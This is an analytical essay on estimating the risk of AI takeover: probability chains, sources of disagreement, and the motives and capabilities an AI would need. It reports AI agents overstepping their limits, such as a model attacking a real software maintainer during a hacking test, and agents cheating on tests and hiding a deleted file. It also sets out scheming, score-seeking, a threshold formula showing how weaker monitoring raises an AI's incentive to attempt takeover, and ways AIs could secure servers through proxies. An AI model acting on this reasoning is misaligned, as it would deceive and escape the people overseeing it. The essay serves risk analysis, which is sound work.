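Part of the trouble is that people forget the steps are correlated. In an invented example, a disaster needs three things to go wrong. Half of all possible worlds are careless, and in those each thing goes wrong with probability 0.9. The other half are careful, and there the probability is 0.1. Each thing has an overall probability of 0.5, so someone who treats the three as independent gets 0.5³, or 12.5%. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Once one thing has gone wrong, we are probably in a careless world, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%. If it does,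 the chance for the third rises to 89%.

Multiplying also gives 36.5% in this example if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89). The mistake is to use 0.5 for all three. Carlsmith suggested identifying whatever links the steps and making it a separate premise, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence in society's response. But he doubted that everything in his argument was linked in this way. For instance, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how well governments respond to a warning.

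People who quote one number from a chain of estimates often leave out the condition and definition attached to it. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), Yudkowsky mocked the 5% estimate for assuming "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Carlsmith's 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower class than agents, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction when others pointed this out.

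A single chain also covers only one route to takeover, and there could be several. The total probability is 1 minus the chance that every route fails, which is the product of (1 − p) over all the routes, where p is the probability of each route. If someone gave 5% to Cotra's route, 3% to Christiano's 2023 route and 2% to everything else (these numbers are invented), the total would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 9.7%, nearly twice the probability of the most likely route.

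The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but they probably aren't. They all need systems with some reason to take control, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, if the less likely routes could succeed only when the most likely one did, the total probability would be just 5%. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds, whereas it makes a chain of steps more likely than multiplying independent probabilities would suggest.

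Carlsmith accepted that his six premises leave out some routes. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. In 2021 he thought such cases might add a percentage point or two, and he told Soares he did not think they made up more than half of the total risk.

Soares's deeper objection was that Carlsmith made catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on a chain of conditions. We could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own view.

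The two chains can't both be right, even if each seems reasonable, because a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival add up to only 27.5%. Perhaps survival doesn't require all three conditions, or perhaps the premises of the catastrophe argument deserve higher probabilities. Writing out both chains takes a few minutes and shows how much an estimate depends on the framing.

### Measuring where a gap comes from

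Suppose two people have allowed for all this and still disagree. The example in this table is invented.

| Step | Person A | Person B | A divided by B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motives: AI systems have aims that give them reason to take control | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 50% |
| Capability: given those aims, they are able to do it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 15% |
| Not stopped: given both, nobody notices and stops them in time | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 35% |
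| Takeover | 15% | 0.15% | 100 | 100% |

Person A's total is a hundred times Person B's, because their estimates differ by a factor of 10 on motives, 2 on capability and 5 on detection. Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, so we can calculate how much each step contributes to the gap. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, and the logarithms of 10, 2 and 5 are 1, about 0.3 and about 0.7. Motives therefore account for half of the gap, detection for about 35% and capability for about 15%.

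If we count percentage points instead, which would be more natural, the result depends on the order in which the two people settle their differences. If B adopts A's view of motives first, B's total rises from 0.15% to 1.5%, a change of 1.35 points. If B adopts A's views on the other two steps first, B's total is already 1.5%, and adopting A's view of motives then adds 13.5 points. In both cases the change of view on motives multiplies the total by ten, so the change in the logarithm is the same.

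A step is a crux for someone only if changing their mind about it would change their decision, so the step that accounts for the largest share of a gap may not be a crux. Suppose B would support some expensive precaution if the risk were above 1%. Adopting A's view of motives alone would raise B's estimate to 1.5%. Adopting only A's view of detection would raise it to 0.75%, and only A's view of capability to 0.3%, so neither would change B's decision. Motives are then B's only crux of the three. If B's threshold were 10%, no single step would be a crux, and A would have to change B's mind about all three.

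The method fails if anyone answers zero, since zero has no logarithm. It also treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the difference between 10% and 100%, although hardly anyone could say what evidence separates 0.1% from 1%. One step may therefore get a huge share only because someone chose a small number carelessly. It is worth asking each person for a range before relying on the shares.

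The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Without the catastrophe premise, his numbers imply a 5.4% chance of takeover and theirs imply about 0.5%, a tenfold gap. His probability is 8 times theirs for disempowerment and 2.6 times theirs for high-impact failures, but their combined probability for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty is twice his. On a log scale, disempowerment accounts for 89% of the gap, high-impact failures for 41%, and the other three premises for minus 30%.

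If the superforecasters came to agree with Carlsmith about how hard alignment is, their overall estimate would fall and the gap between them would widen. They would be more likely to narrow it by discussing what happens after a trillion-dollar failure.

Soares and Carlsmith did discuss it. Soares thought few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity, so a survivable failure of that size was unlikely to come before a takeover. He also expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they were wasting the warning about pandemics from the coronavirus. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, and said he had been thinking of raising his probability of disempowerment to allow for its link with large failures. But he pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that drew a strong response. He could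 imagine that if an AI system's failed attack killed 50 million people, research would be banned and countries would threaten to bomb each other's computing clusters.

### Root disagreements among podcast guests

After finding the step where two people part, we still have to work out what kind of disagreement they have. They might have different information about the present, different expectations, or different beliefs about what causes what, or they might want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to sort the public argument about AI risk along these lines, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has many guests from science and technology.

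They took 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, all but two of them usable, and had language models read them. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

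The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as conclusions that one person could not hold together. They searched these pairs for premises that contradicted each other and marked some of the contradictions as root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if all other differences between the two arguments were settled.

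| Type of disagreement | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the remainder concerns definitions. More of the guests' arguments were about facts than about anything else, but facts produced only about half as many root disagreements as that share would suggest. Forecasts made up a small part of what the guests said but a quarter of their root disagreements. Conflicts over values were uncommon, which matches what forecasters with opposing views found when they spent months working through the subject together.

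These types of disagreement call for different remedies. Koçak and colleagues suggest that people can narrow causal disagreements through research and update forecasts as evidence comes in, while a conflict of values may need negotiation. If their proportions are right, about two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are of kinds that evidence could reduce, even before counting disagreements about facts.

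There are good reasons not to lean on the exact percentages. One host chose all the guests, and his show favours scientific and technical conversation. People's stated reasons may also differ from their private ones. The 7,526 pairs sound like a large sample, but they come from at most 193 conclusions, each reused many times. (The researchers allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, and the excess of causal disagreements survived.)

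The models' readings are also uncertain. The two models that did the first reading found the same conflict 74% of the time and agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, not with the interviews, and they didn't check how the disagreements were classified. On this evidence, a result like "causes and forecasts matter more than values" is probably reliable, but the difference between 40% and 35% is too small to rely on.

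The comparison of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, shows what the method can find. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them by developing AI gradually. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments and traced them to three roots:

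- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones and make a failure recoverable
- whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

The other four contradictions follow from the disagreement about gradual progress. In one of them, LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of small improvements, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. They could not settle which comparison is better by arguing about it while they expect such different rates of progress.

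I am less sure than the models were that the two conclusions contradict each other. Someone could accept that no one can guarantee control forever and still think the risk is manageable, just as we fly in planes that no one can guarantee won't crash. Yampolskiy would reply that a plane crash leaves survivors elsewhere who can learn from it, which returns to the root disagreement about second chances. It would help to ask both men for a probability and a date before deciding how far apart they are.

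The method can also miss a disagreement when only one person raises the point. LeCun argued that evolution gave social animals a desire to dominate, and that people have no significant incentive to build the same desire into AI. This claim about motives would be decisive for many people. Yampolskiy's extracted argument contains no response to it, so it is not among the seven contradictions.

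## Judging motives

LeCun's remark about evolution concerns only one motive, a desire to dominate. He could be right that nobody will build that desire into AI and still be wrong about takeover, because most arguments that AI could have dangerous motives don't rely on it. They are about when taking control would help a system reach some other goal, such as a high score.

### Four kinds of motive and what they predict

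A schemer, like the one in Christiano's 2023 talk, behaves well now to serve a hidden aim. That aim only has to be long-term enough to be worth waiting for, and the system has to understand that its developers would retrain or delete it if it behaved badly today.

A score-seeker aims to get a high score on its task by any means that works. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be part of training, a test, or a monitor during use. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. If that objective is hidden and long-term, the model is a schemer, though in training it may look just like a score-seeker.

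A system might also seek power as a means to some other goal. Many goals that have nothing to do with control are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to interfere. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith relied on it in his 2021 argument. It can apply to both schemers and score-seekers, since taking control could help either achieve its goals.

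Finally, a system may have no stable aim. Its aim could depend on the wording of its instructions, the role it is playing or what other agents have just done.

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, but one test is faulty and no correct program can pass it. The four motives lead to different behaviour.

| Motive | With the faulty test | Under closer monitoring | With control within reach |
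|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden long-term aim (schemer) | Reports the fault, to keep its developers' trust | No visible change | Attempts a takeover once the odds are good enough |
| A high score (score-seeker) | Cheats if the cheat will score well | Cheats less, or hides it better | Attempts a takeover only if that secures its score better than doing the work |
| Some other aim that power would serve | Gathers more access or computing power than the job needs | Gathers less, or does so quietly | Attempts a takeover if the power is worth the risk |
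| No stable aim | Cheats in some runs and reports the fault in others | Hard to predict | May do serious damage, but struggles to follow one plan for months |

A schemer and a well-behaved system would both report the fault, so good behaviour is evidence against score-seeking but only weak evidence against scheming. Frequent, clumsy cheating is evidence against scheming, because a competent schemer would not risk its developers' trust for one coding score.

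### The case for dangerous motives

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra argued in detail from the way companies trained AI in 2022. She imagined a company, Magma, that uses human feedback and other measures of performance to train a model, Alex, on a wide variety of difficult tasks. She assumed that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training is enough to produce a model that can do frontier science by itself, and that Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Under these assumptions, she thought a takeover was more likely than not.

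Alex becomes good at making plans and learns a lot about its own situation, including how Magma trains it and what its human evaluators are like. Those evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes gets a higher reward than honesty. Since training pushes Alex towards whatever gets the most reward, Alex learns to look safe at all times and to manipulate people when that increases its reward. Cotra called this playing the training game.

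The damage stays small while Magma can easily shut Alex down. But Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and they change the world faster than people can follow. If Alex wants reward, its best strategy is then to seize control of the reward and stop anyone from taking it back. If Alex wants something else, control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that. Cotra's conclusion therefore didn't depend on knowing which motive training had produced. She expected Alex to become more patient if Magma caught and penalised an early attempt to seize control.

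Cotra did not believe all her assumptions. She assumed that companies would race and take weak precautions so that she could set aside the usual argument over how people would respond to warning signs. Someone who thinks companies would slow down in time can therefore still accept everything she wrote about Alex. A more direct objection is that training might give Alex habits that score well without making it care what happens after the current task.

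Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* presents the counting argument for expecting longer-term aims. To score well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific aim, such as doing what its developers intend or getting a high score, whereas a schemer can have nearly any long-term aim, because each gives it the same reason to do well in training. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer if nothing else favours either.

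Carlsmith did not think anyone could turn this into a precise calculation. He preferred the looser argument that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. One reason he gave for doubting that models would scheme was that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how to behave, which training might eliminate as wasted effort.

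### Objections to the case

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would lead to a false prediction about neural networks in general. A network that has learned to label training photographs as cats or dogs could label ten new ones in 1,024 ways, all consistent with perfect performance in training but only one entirely right. If we simply counted these ways, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on new photographs, but in practice networks often do very well.

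One answer is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights, since those are what training adjusts. Far more settings may produce a simple rule for recognising cats than produce any particular random labelling. This defends counting in principle, but it doesn't help much with schemers, because nobody knows how many settings produce a hidden long-term aim and how many produce an honest one. The counting argument is a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a particular probability.

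Carlsmith repeats a similar objection in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, crediting it to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car to break down, because engineers do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI system's motives with enough precision. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems meant to prove the general point face five challenges.

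LeCun's objection is about where a dangerous motive would come from. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a similar position, that we have no more reason to worry about AI turning murderous than about a robot vacuum cleaner doing so, because the impulse would have no source. He rejects the comparison because training is more like growing something than building it, and AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating that nobody asked for. *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* grants that nobody has an economic incentive to build a power-seeking AI that kills everybody, but replies that nobody knows how to shape a system's motives precisely. The incentives LeCun points to affect what developers try to build, but they can end up with a system whose motives they didn't intend.

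Amodei is nearly as critical of the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. The usual argument is that gaining power helps with many different tasks, so a model that practises enough of them will learn to seek power in general. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument for proof. He doubts its assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses every action as a means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these characters rather than install a new goal.

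He still takes misalignment seriously. Some of the strange behaviours that training produces will be persistent and coherent, some of those will be destructive, and in capable systems they could do great harm. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. Neither motive has to involve a plan to gain power.

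Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals a system has makes no difference. He argued that a superintelligence pursuing both paperclips and staples would use up the world's resources just as surely as one pursuing only paperclips, and that theorists use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Other critics added that power is also useful to a system with mixed motives, and that a sufficiently advanced system would outgrow its present inconsistencies.

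Yudkowsky's reply works for a system that can have whatever it wants, but for a weaker system a second aim can be decisive. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with their family. Taking over the world would let them keep checking that the paperclip exists, but it would require a month away from home, so they stay. They would choose differently only if they could take over without giving anything up. So Amodei and Yudkowsky partly disagree about how easy takeover would be.

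### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking a takeover

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith set out three conditions that a system must meet before it would rationally try to take power.

- **Agency.** The system makes plans, its plans drive its behaviour, and it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider plans that involve taking power. A person fetching coffee never weighs up world domination as a way to make sure of getting it.
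- **Motivation.** The system cares about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing computing power but have no time to do it.
- **Incentive.** Taking power looks better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to satisfy the agency condition and nearly satisfy the motivation condition, because companies want AI workers that can run long projects. He is less certain that the work will require a long enough time horizon, since many useful tasks are short. He thinks the incentive condition is the most neglected, including in his own earlier work.

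His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal 10 million dollars. She has about an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under a false name. She would also have to lie and steal, which she may not want to do, and she may dread getting caught. She weighs all this against her present life, which might be quite pleasant.

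We can turn the comparison into a formula. Let S be the value that a system places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps needed to get there. Let F be its value for a failed attempt, C its value for continuing to cooperate, and p its own estimate of its chance of success. An attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so it pays only if

pS + (1 − p)F > C.

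Subtracting F from both sides gives p(S − F) > C − F. As long as the system prefers success to failure, dividing by S − F gives the threshold:

p > (C − F)/(S − F).

With S = 100 and F = 0, a system that values cooperation at 60 needs a better than 60% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If it values cooperation at only 5, it needs a better than 5% chance. The employee has even odds, so she should steal only if she values her present life at less than the midpoint between the values of success and failure.

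Developers can raise the threshold in several ways. If they make failure much worse for the system, so that F is −100, the threshold becomes 80% for the system with C = 60 and 52.5% for the one with C = 5. If every route to takeover requires lies, a dislike of lying might take 30 points off S. With F back at 0, the first system would then need a chance of success above about 86%, but the second would still need only about 7%. If the dislike took more than 40 points off S, the first system would never make the attempt, because even success would be worth less to it than cooperation.

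By cooperating, a schemer also keeps the chance to attempt a takeover later. If it expects to be far more capable next year, it has a good reason to behave well now, even if it gains nothing else from its work. If its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different aims, it loses that reason and may attempt a takeover despite poor odds of success.

Capability and detection affect the decision through p, the chance of success. Suppose a system would succeed half the time if nobody interfered, but monitoring would stop nine attempts in ten. Then p is 5%, which is exactly the threshold for a system with C = 5 and F = 0. If monitoring stops only half of the attempts, p rises to 25%, and that system now has a strong reason to try even though its aims haven't changed. A system with C = 60 still wouldn't have a strong reason to try.

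Two people can therefore agree on what a system values but disagree about whether it has a motive for takeover, because they assume different odds of success. Carlsmith suspects that many sceptics doubt AI will be able to take over easily, and would worry much more if they accepted that it could. In his account, the classic arguments assume a system so powerful that it will almost certainly succeed and can choose among many routes. The risk of failure then hardly matters, the system can find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, and even a slight preference for having control is enough to motivate a takeover. For a weaker system, the details of its motives matter a great deal. The same reasoning helps explain why people with very different values seldom try to overthrow one another, because most would probably fail and they have a lot to lose.

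All of this depends on the system's own estimate of its chances. A system that overestimates them may try too early and fail visibly, which would at least warn people.

### Whether score-seekers alone could take over

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, many people were reassured by the agents' apparent lack of ambition. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an automated scorer worked. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a post that month that the agents' behaviour roughly fitted score-seeking, and that score-seekers could still take over if they were capable enough.

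Christiano argued in 2023 that a powerful system might protect its score by making sure no human can lower it. It might do this even if people would happily give it the score it wants. Redwood thinks a score-seeker would need to be somewhat more capable than a schemer before it posed this danger, and the threshold formula shows why. If honest work already earns a score-seeker 95 out of 100 and a failed takeover earns it nothing, a takeover has to be more than 95% likely to succeed before it is worth attempting. When the task is too hard to do honestly, the score from honest work might fall to 5, and the system has much less to lose by attempting a takeover.

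The time horizon is a more serious obstacle. A system that cares only about its score on this afternoon's task gains nothing from a takeover that finishes next year. The takeover would have to be very quick, or the system would have to care about scores well beyond the current task. Redwood acknowledges that score-seeking may be unstable and could turn into longer-term ambition while a model is in use. Developers could also push a model in that direction by penalising only the cheats they notice, a risk Christiano had raised too.

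Redwood nevertheless worries less about score-seekers than about schemers. A score-seeker has less reason to sabotage research on future systems. It is also less likely to protect other misbehaving agents, because a score-seeker that works as a monitor can improve its own score by reporting them, though Redwood noted that training agents to cooperate might undo this. Since score-seekers care less about getting caught after the fact, people are more likely to see worse incidents before a catastrophe.

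Score-seekers could also contribute to a takeover without attempting one. If companies rely on them to make the next generation of AI safe, they may get research that looks convincing but does not work. People might then hand control to a more dangerous successor because it passed every test.

One critic, commenting on Redwood Research's post, found the reasoning coherent but thought the incident did not establish it. People inferred score-seeking from the models' behaviour rather than observing it directly. The attack involved two models, one of them unreleased, with safeguards deliberately reduced for a hacking test. It provided no evidence that either model had an objective that persisted across settings, let alone a lasting drive for power. The critic was more concerned about ordinary jobs, where an agent with a legitimate goal might treat a restriction as one more obstacle.

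Another objection is that a system that cares about looking successful would be bad at conspiring. A takeover is a long project with many steps that are hard to check, and a group of agents that fake their results for one another would probably bungle it. This is a good reason to doubt that today's systems that cheat carelessly could take over. But if the agents are careless because of what they want rather than because they lack skill, they might work far more carefully on a plan that served them. A future system that can run factories and laboratories reliably must also have overcome the problem in some form.

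### When the task outweighs the harm

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

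During the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to believe so, the incident was more of a factual mistake than a sign of bad motives. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also separately asked it direct questions about what it was doing.

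With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, although the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

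The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It frequently cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a wish to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect.

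The attack looks more like score-seeking, or a strong drive to finish the job, than like scheming, because a schemer would have had little to gain from something so conspicuous. The model judged the attack wrong when questioned but carried it out when working, which also fits the idea that it has no single stable aim. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. If so, an agent's answers may be a poor guide to its motives.

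The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical barrier, such as failing to set up an account. For Opus 5.5, the main reason was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. In terms of the formula, GPT-5.5 may have held back because p was low, so its rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

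The result is hard to interpret even for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better motives. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite complication. It correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

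### When cheating depends on the setting

If each model had a fixed motive, its rate of cheating should not depend much on what the agents around it do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

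In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in both cases.

Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Just telling a lone agent that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of cheats from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. A score-seeker would respond the same way, though, because it would learn from that statement what the grader rewards. The results for rejected cheats are harder to explain as score-seeking. When an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a method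 from the record, and that some may have copied it because correct code always failed the faulty test and nothing else appeared to work.

The habit of cheating was not very durable. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. A schemer's aim would have to survive much bigger changes of setting than these. But a takeover that relies on many agents joining in, as in Christiano's 2023 scenario, might need only a few examples that appear to succeed.

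Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, found something similar on a small scale. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but never removed it either.

The security company Gray Swan published a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting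 it. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so training capable agents does not inevitably produce a high rate, even within one company.

A low cheating rate is good evidence that a model is not a crude score-seeker, but much weaker evidence that it is not a schemer. A high rate could still be relevant to more serious motives. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. After learning to cheat, the model could also start to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do.

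The rates also depend on task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. The threshold formula predicts this for a score-seeker, because honest work is worth less to it when the work is likely to fail. A company that tests its agents on manageable tasks and then gives them nearly impossible ones could therefore see much more cheating than it expected from its tests.

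## Judging capability and speed

A system's reason to attempt a takeover depends partly on its odds of success, which depend on what it can do. A lone system that outthinks everybody, a huge AI workforce of ordinary ability and a system that already commands weapons would need very different skills to take over, so there is no single threshold, though people often talk as though there were. Evidence that AI is far from having one of these sets of skills may not reduce the danger from the others.

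### Why there is no single threshold

The oldest version of the argument involves one system far above human level. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) recaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account. The system does AI research until it has greatly improved itself. It can then hack software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design weapons that are cheap, quick to build and strong enough to beat human armies. It also plans well enough to avoid attempts that people could detect and stop. Such a system needs almost nothing from people beyond the computers it starts on.

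Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, thought that even AIs no more capable than skilled people could take over if they outnumbered people and had more resources. They would have to cooperate on a vast scale and keep their computers running, but none would need an idea that a human scientist could not have had.

Taking over requires the least ability from AI systems that people have already put in charge. In Christiano's 2023 scenario, AI runs the factories and would fight any war. A system that flies a country's military drones only has to stop obeying when enough other systems do the same, without inventing a weapon or breaking into a network. Testers who measured its skill at science or hacking might find nothing alarming, because its power comes from controlling the drones.

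Doubt that anything could be vastly more intelligent than people is therefore an objection only to Bostrom's version. The expectation that generals will keep AI away from their weapons is a good answer to the drone example, but not to a swarm that steals access. A single route can also require different abilities at different stages, as Cotra's does.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He used figures from an earlier report by Cotra for a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a remote worker could do. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used to train the system could also run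 about 300 million copies for a year.

That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thought their number could quickly reach billions.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. He assumed that running each copy would take one tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the computing power used for the same training run would be enough for only 30 million copies. But later figures are in a similar range. In January 2026, Amodei expected that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies would do as many hours of thinking as 10 to 100 million people. By the same measure,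 the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which run at fifty times human speed, are equivalent to 15 million people.

Multiplying the number of AI copies by their speed overstates what fast copies can do. A copy that thinks fifty times faster than a chemist still waits just as long for a reaction to finish, and Amodei noted that the physical world's response time may limit such systems.

A large workforce is also dangerous only if its members work together. Karnofsky began by assuming they would, asking who would win if, for some weird reason, people consistently built AIs that coordinated to overthrow humanity. This assumption matters most in his answer to the objection that no single system could dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. He replies that if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, it makes no difference who owns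 them.

That is true if the AIs all take the same side. But suppose only one company's systems turn on people, and that company has a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Loyal systems would then outnumber disloyal ones by four to one, and Karnofsky's calculation would be a reason to expect a strong defence. If every company trains its models in much the same way, though, the models may share the same flaw, and there may be no loyal systems to call on. Two people who disagree about the "balance of power" may therefore agree about capability but disagree about whether motives go wrong in one company's models or in every company's.

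People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky agreed that this would hinder the AIs, but thought that a large population of them would find a way round it. They would need what he called a headquarters, property where they could run computers safely. They might pay, trick or threaten people to get them to rent servers and buy land on their behalf, so that everything officially belonged to a human. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and fake the signs of normal work. Once established, a headquarters could grow until attacking it no longer seemed worth the losses, as is true of many small countries today. He offered all this as speculation.

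Keeping the number of AIs small might not solve the problem. If people restricted human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to any AI that escaped. A single AI could hack or rent a few servers, copy itself and earn money to rent more, with few other AIs competing for computing power. To outsiders, this might look like people running a trading firm.

### From cognitive skill to hard power

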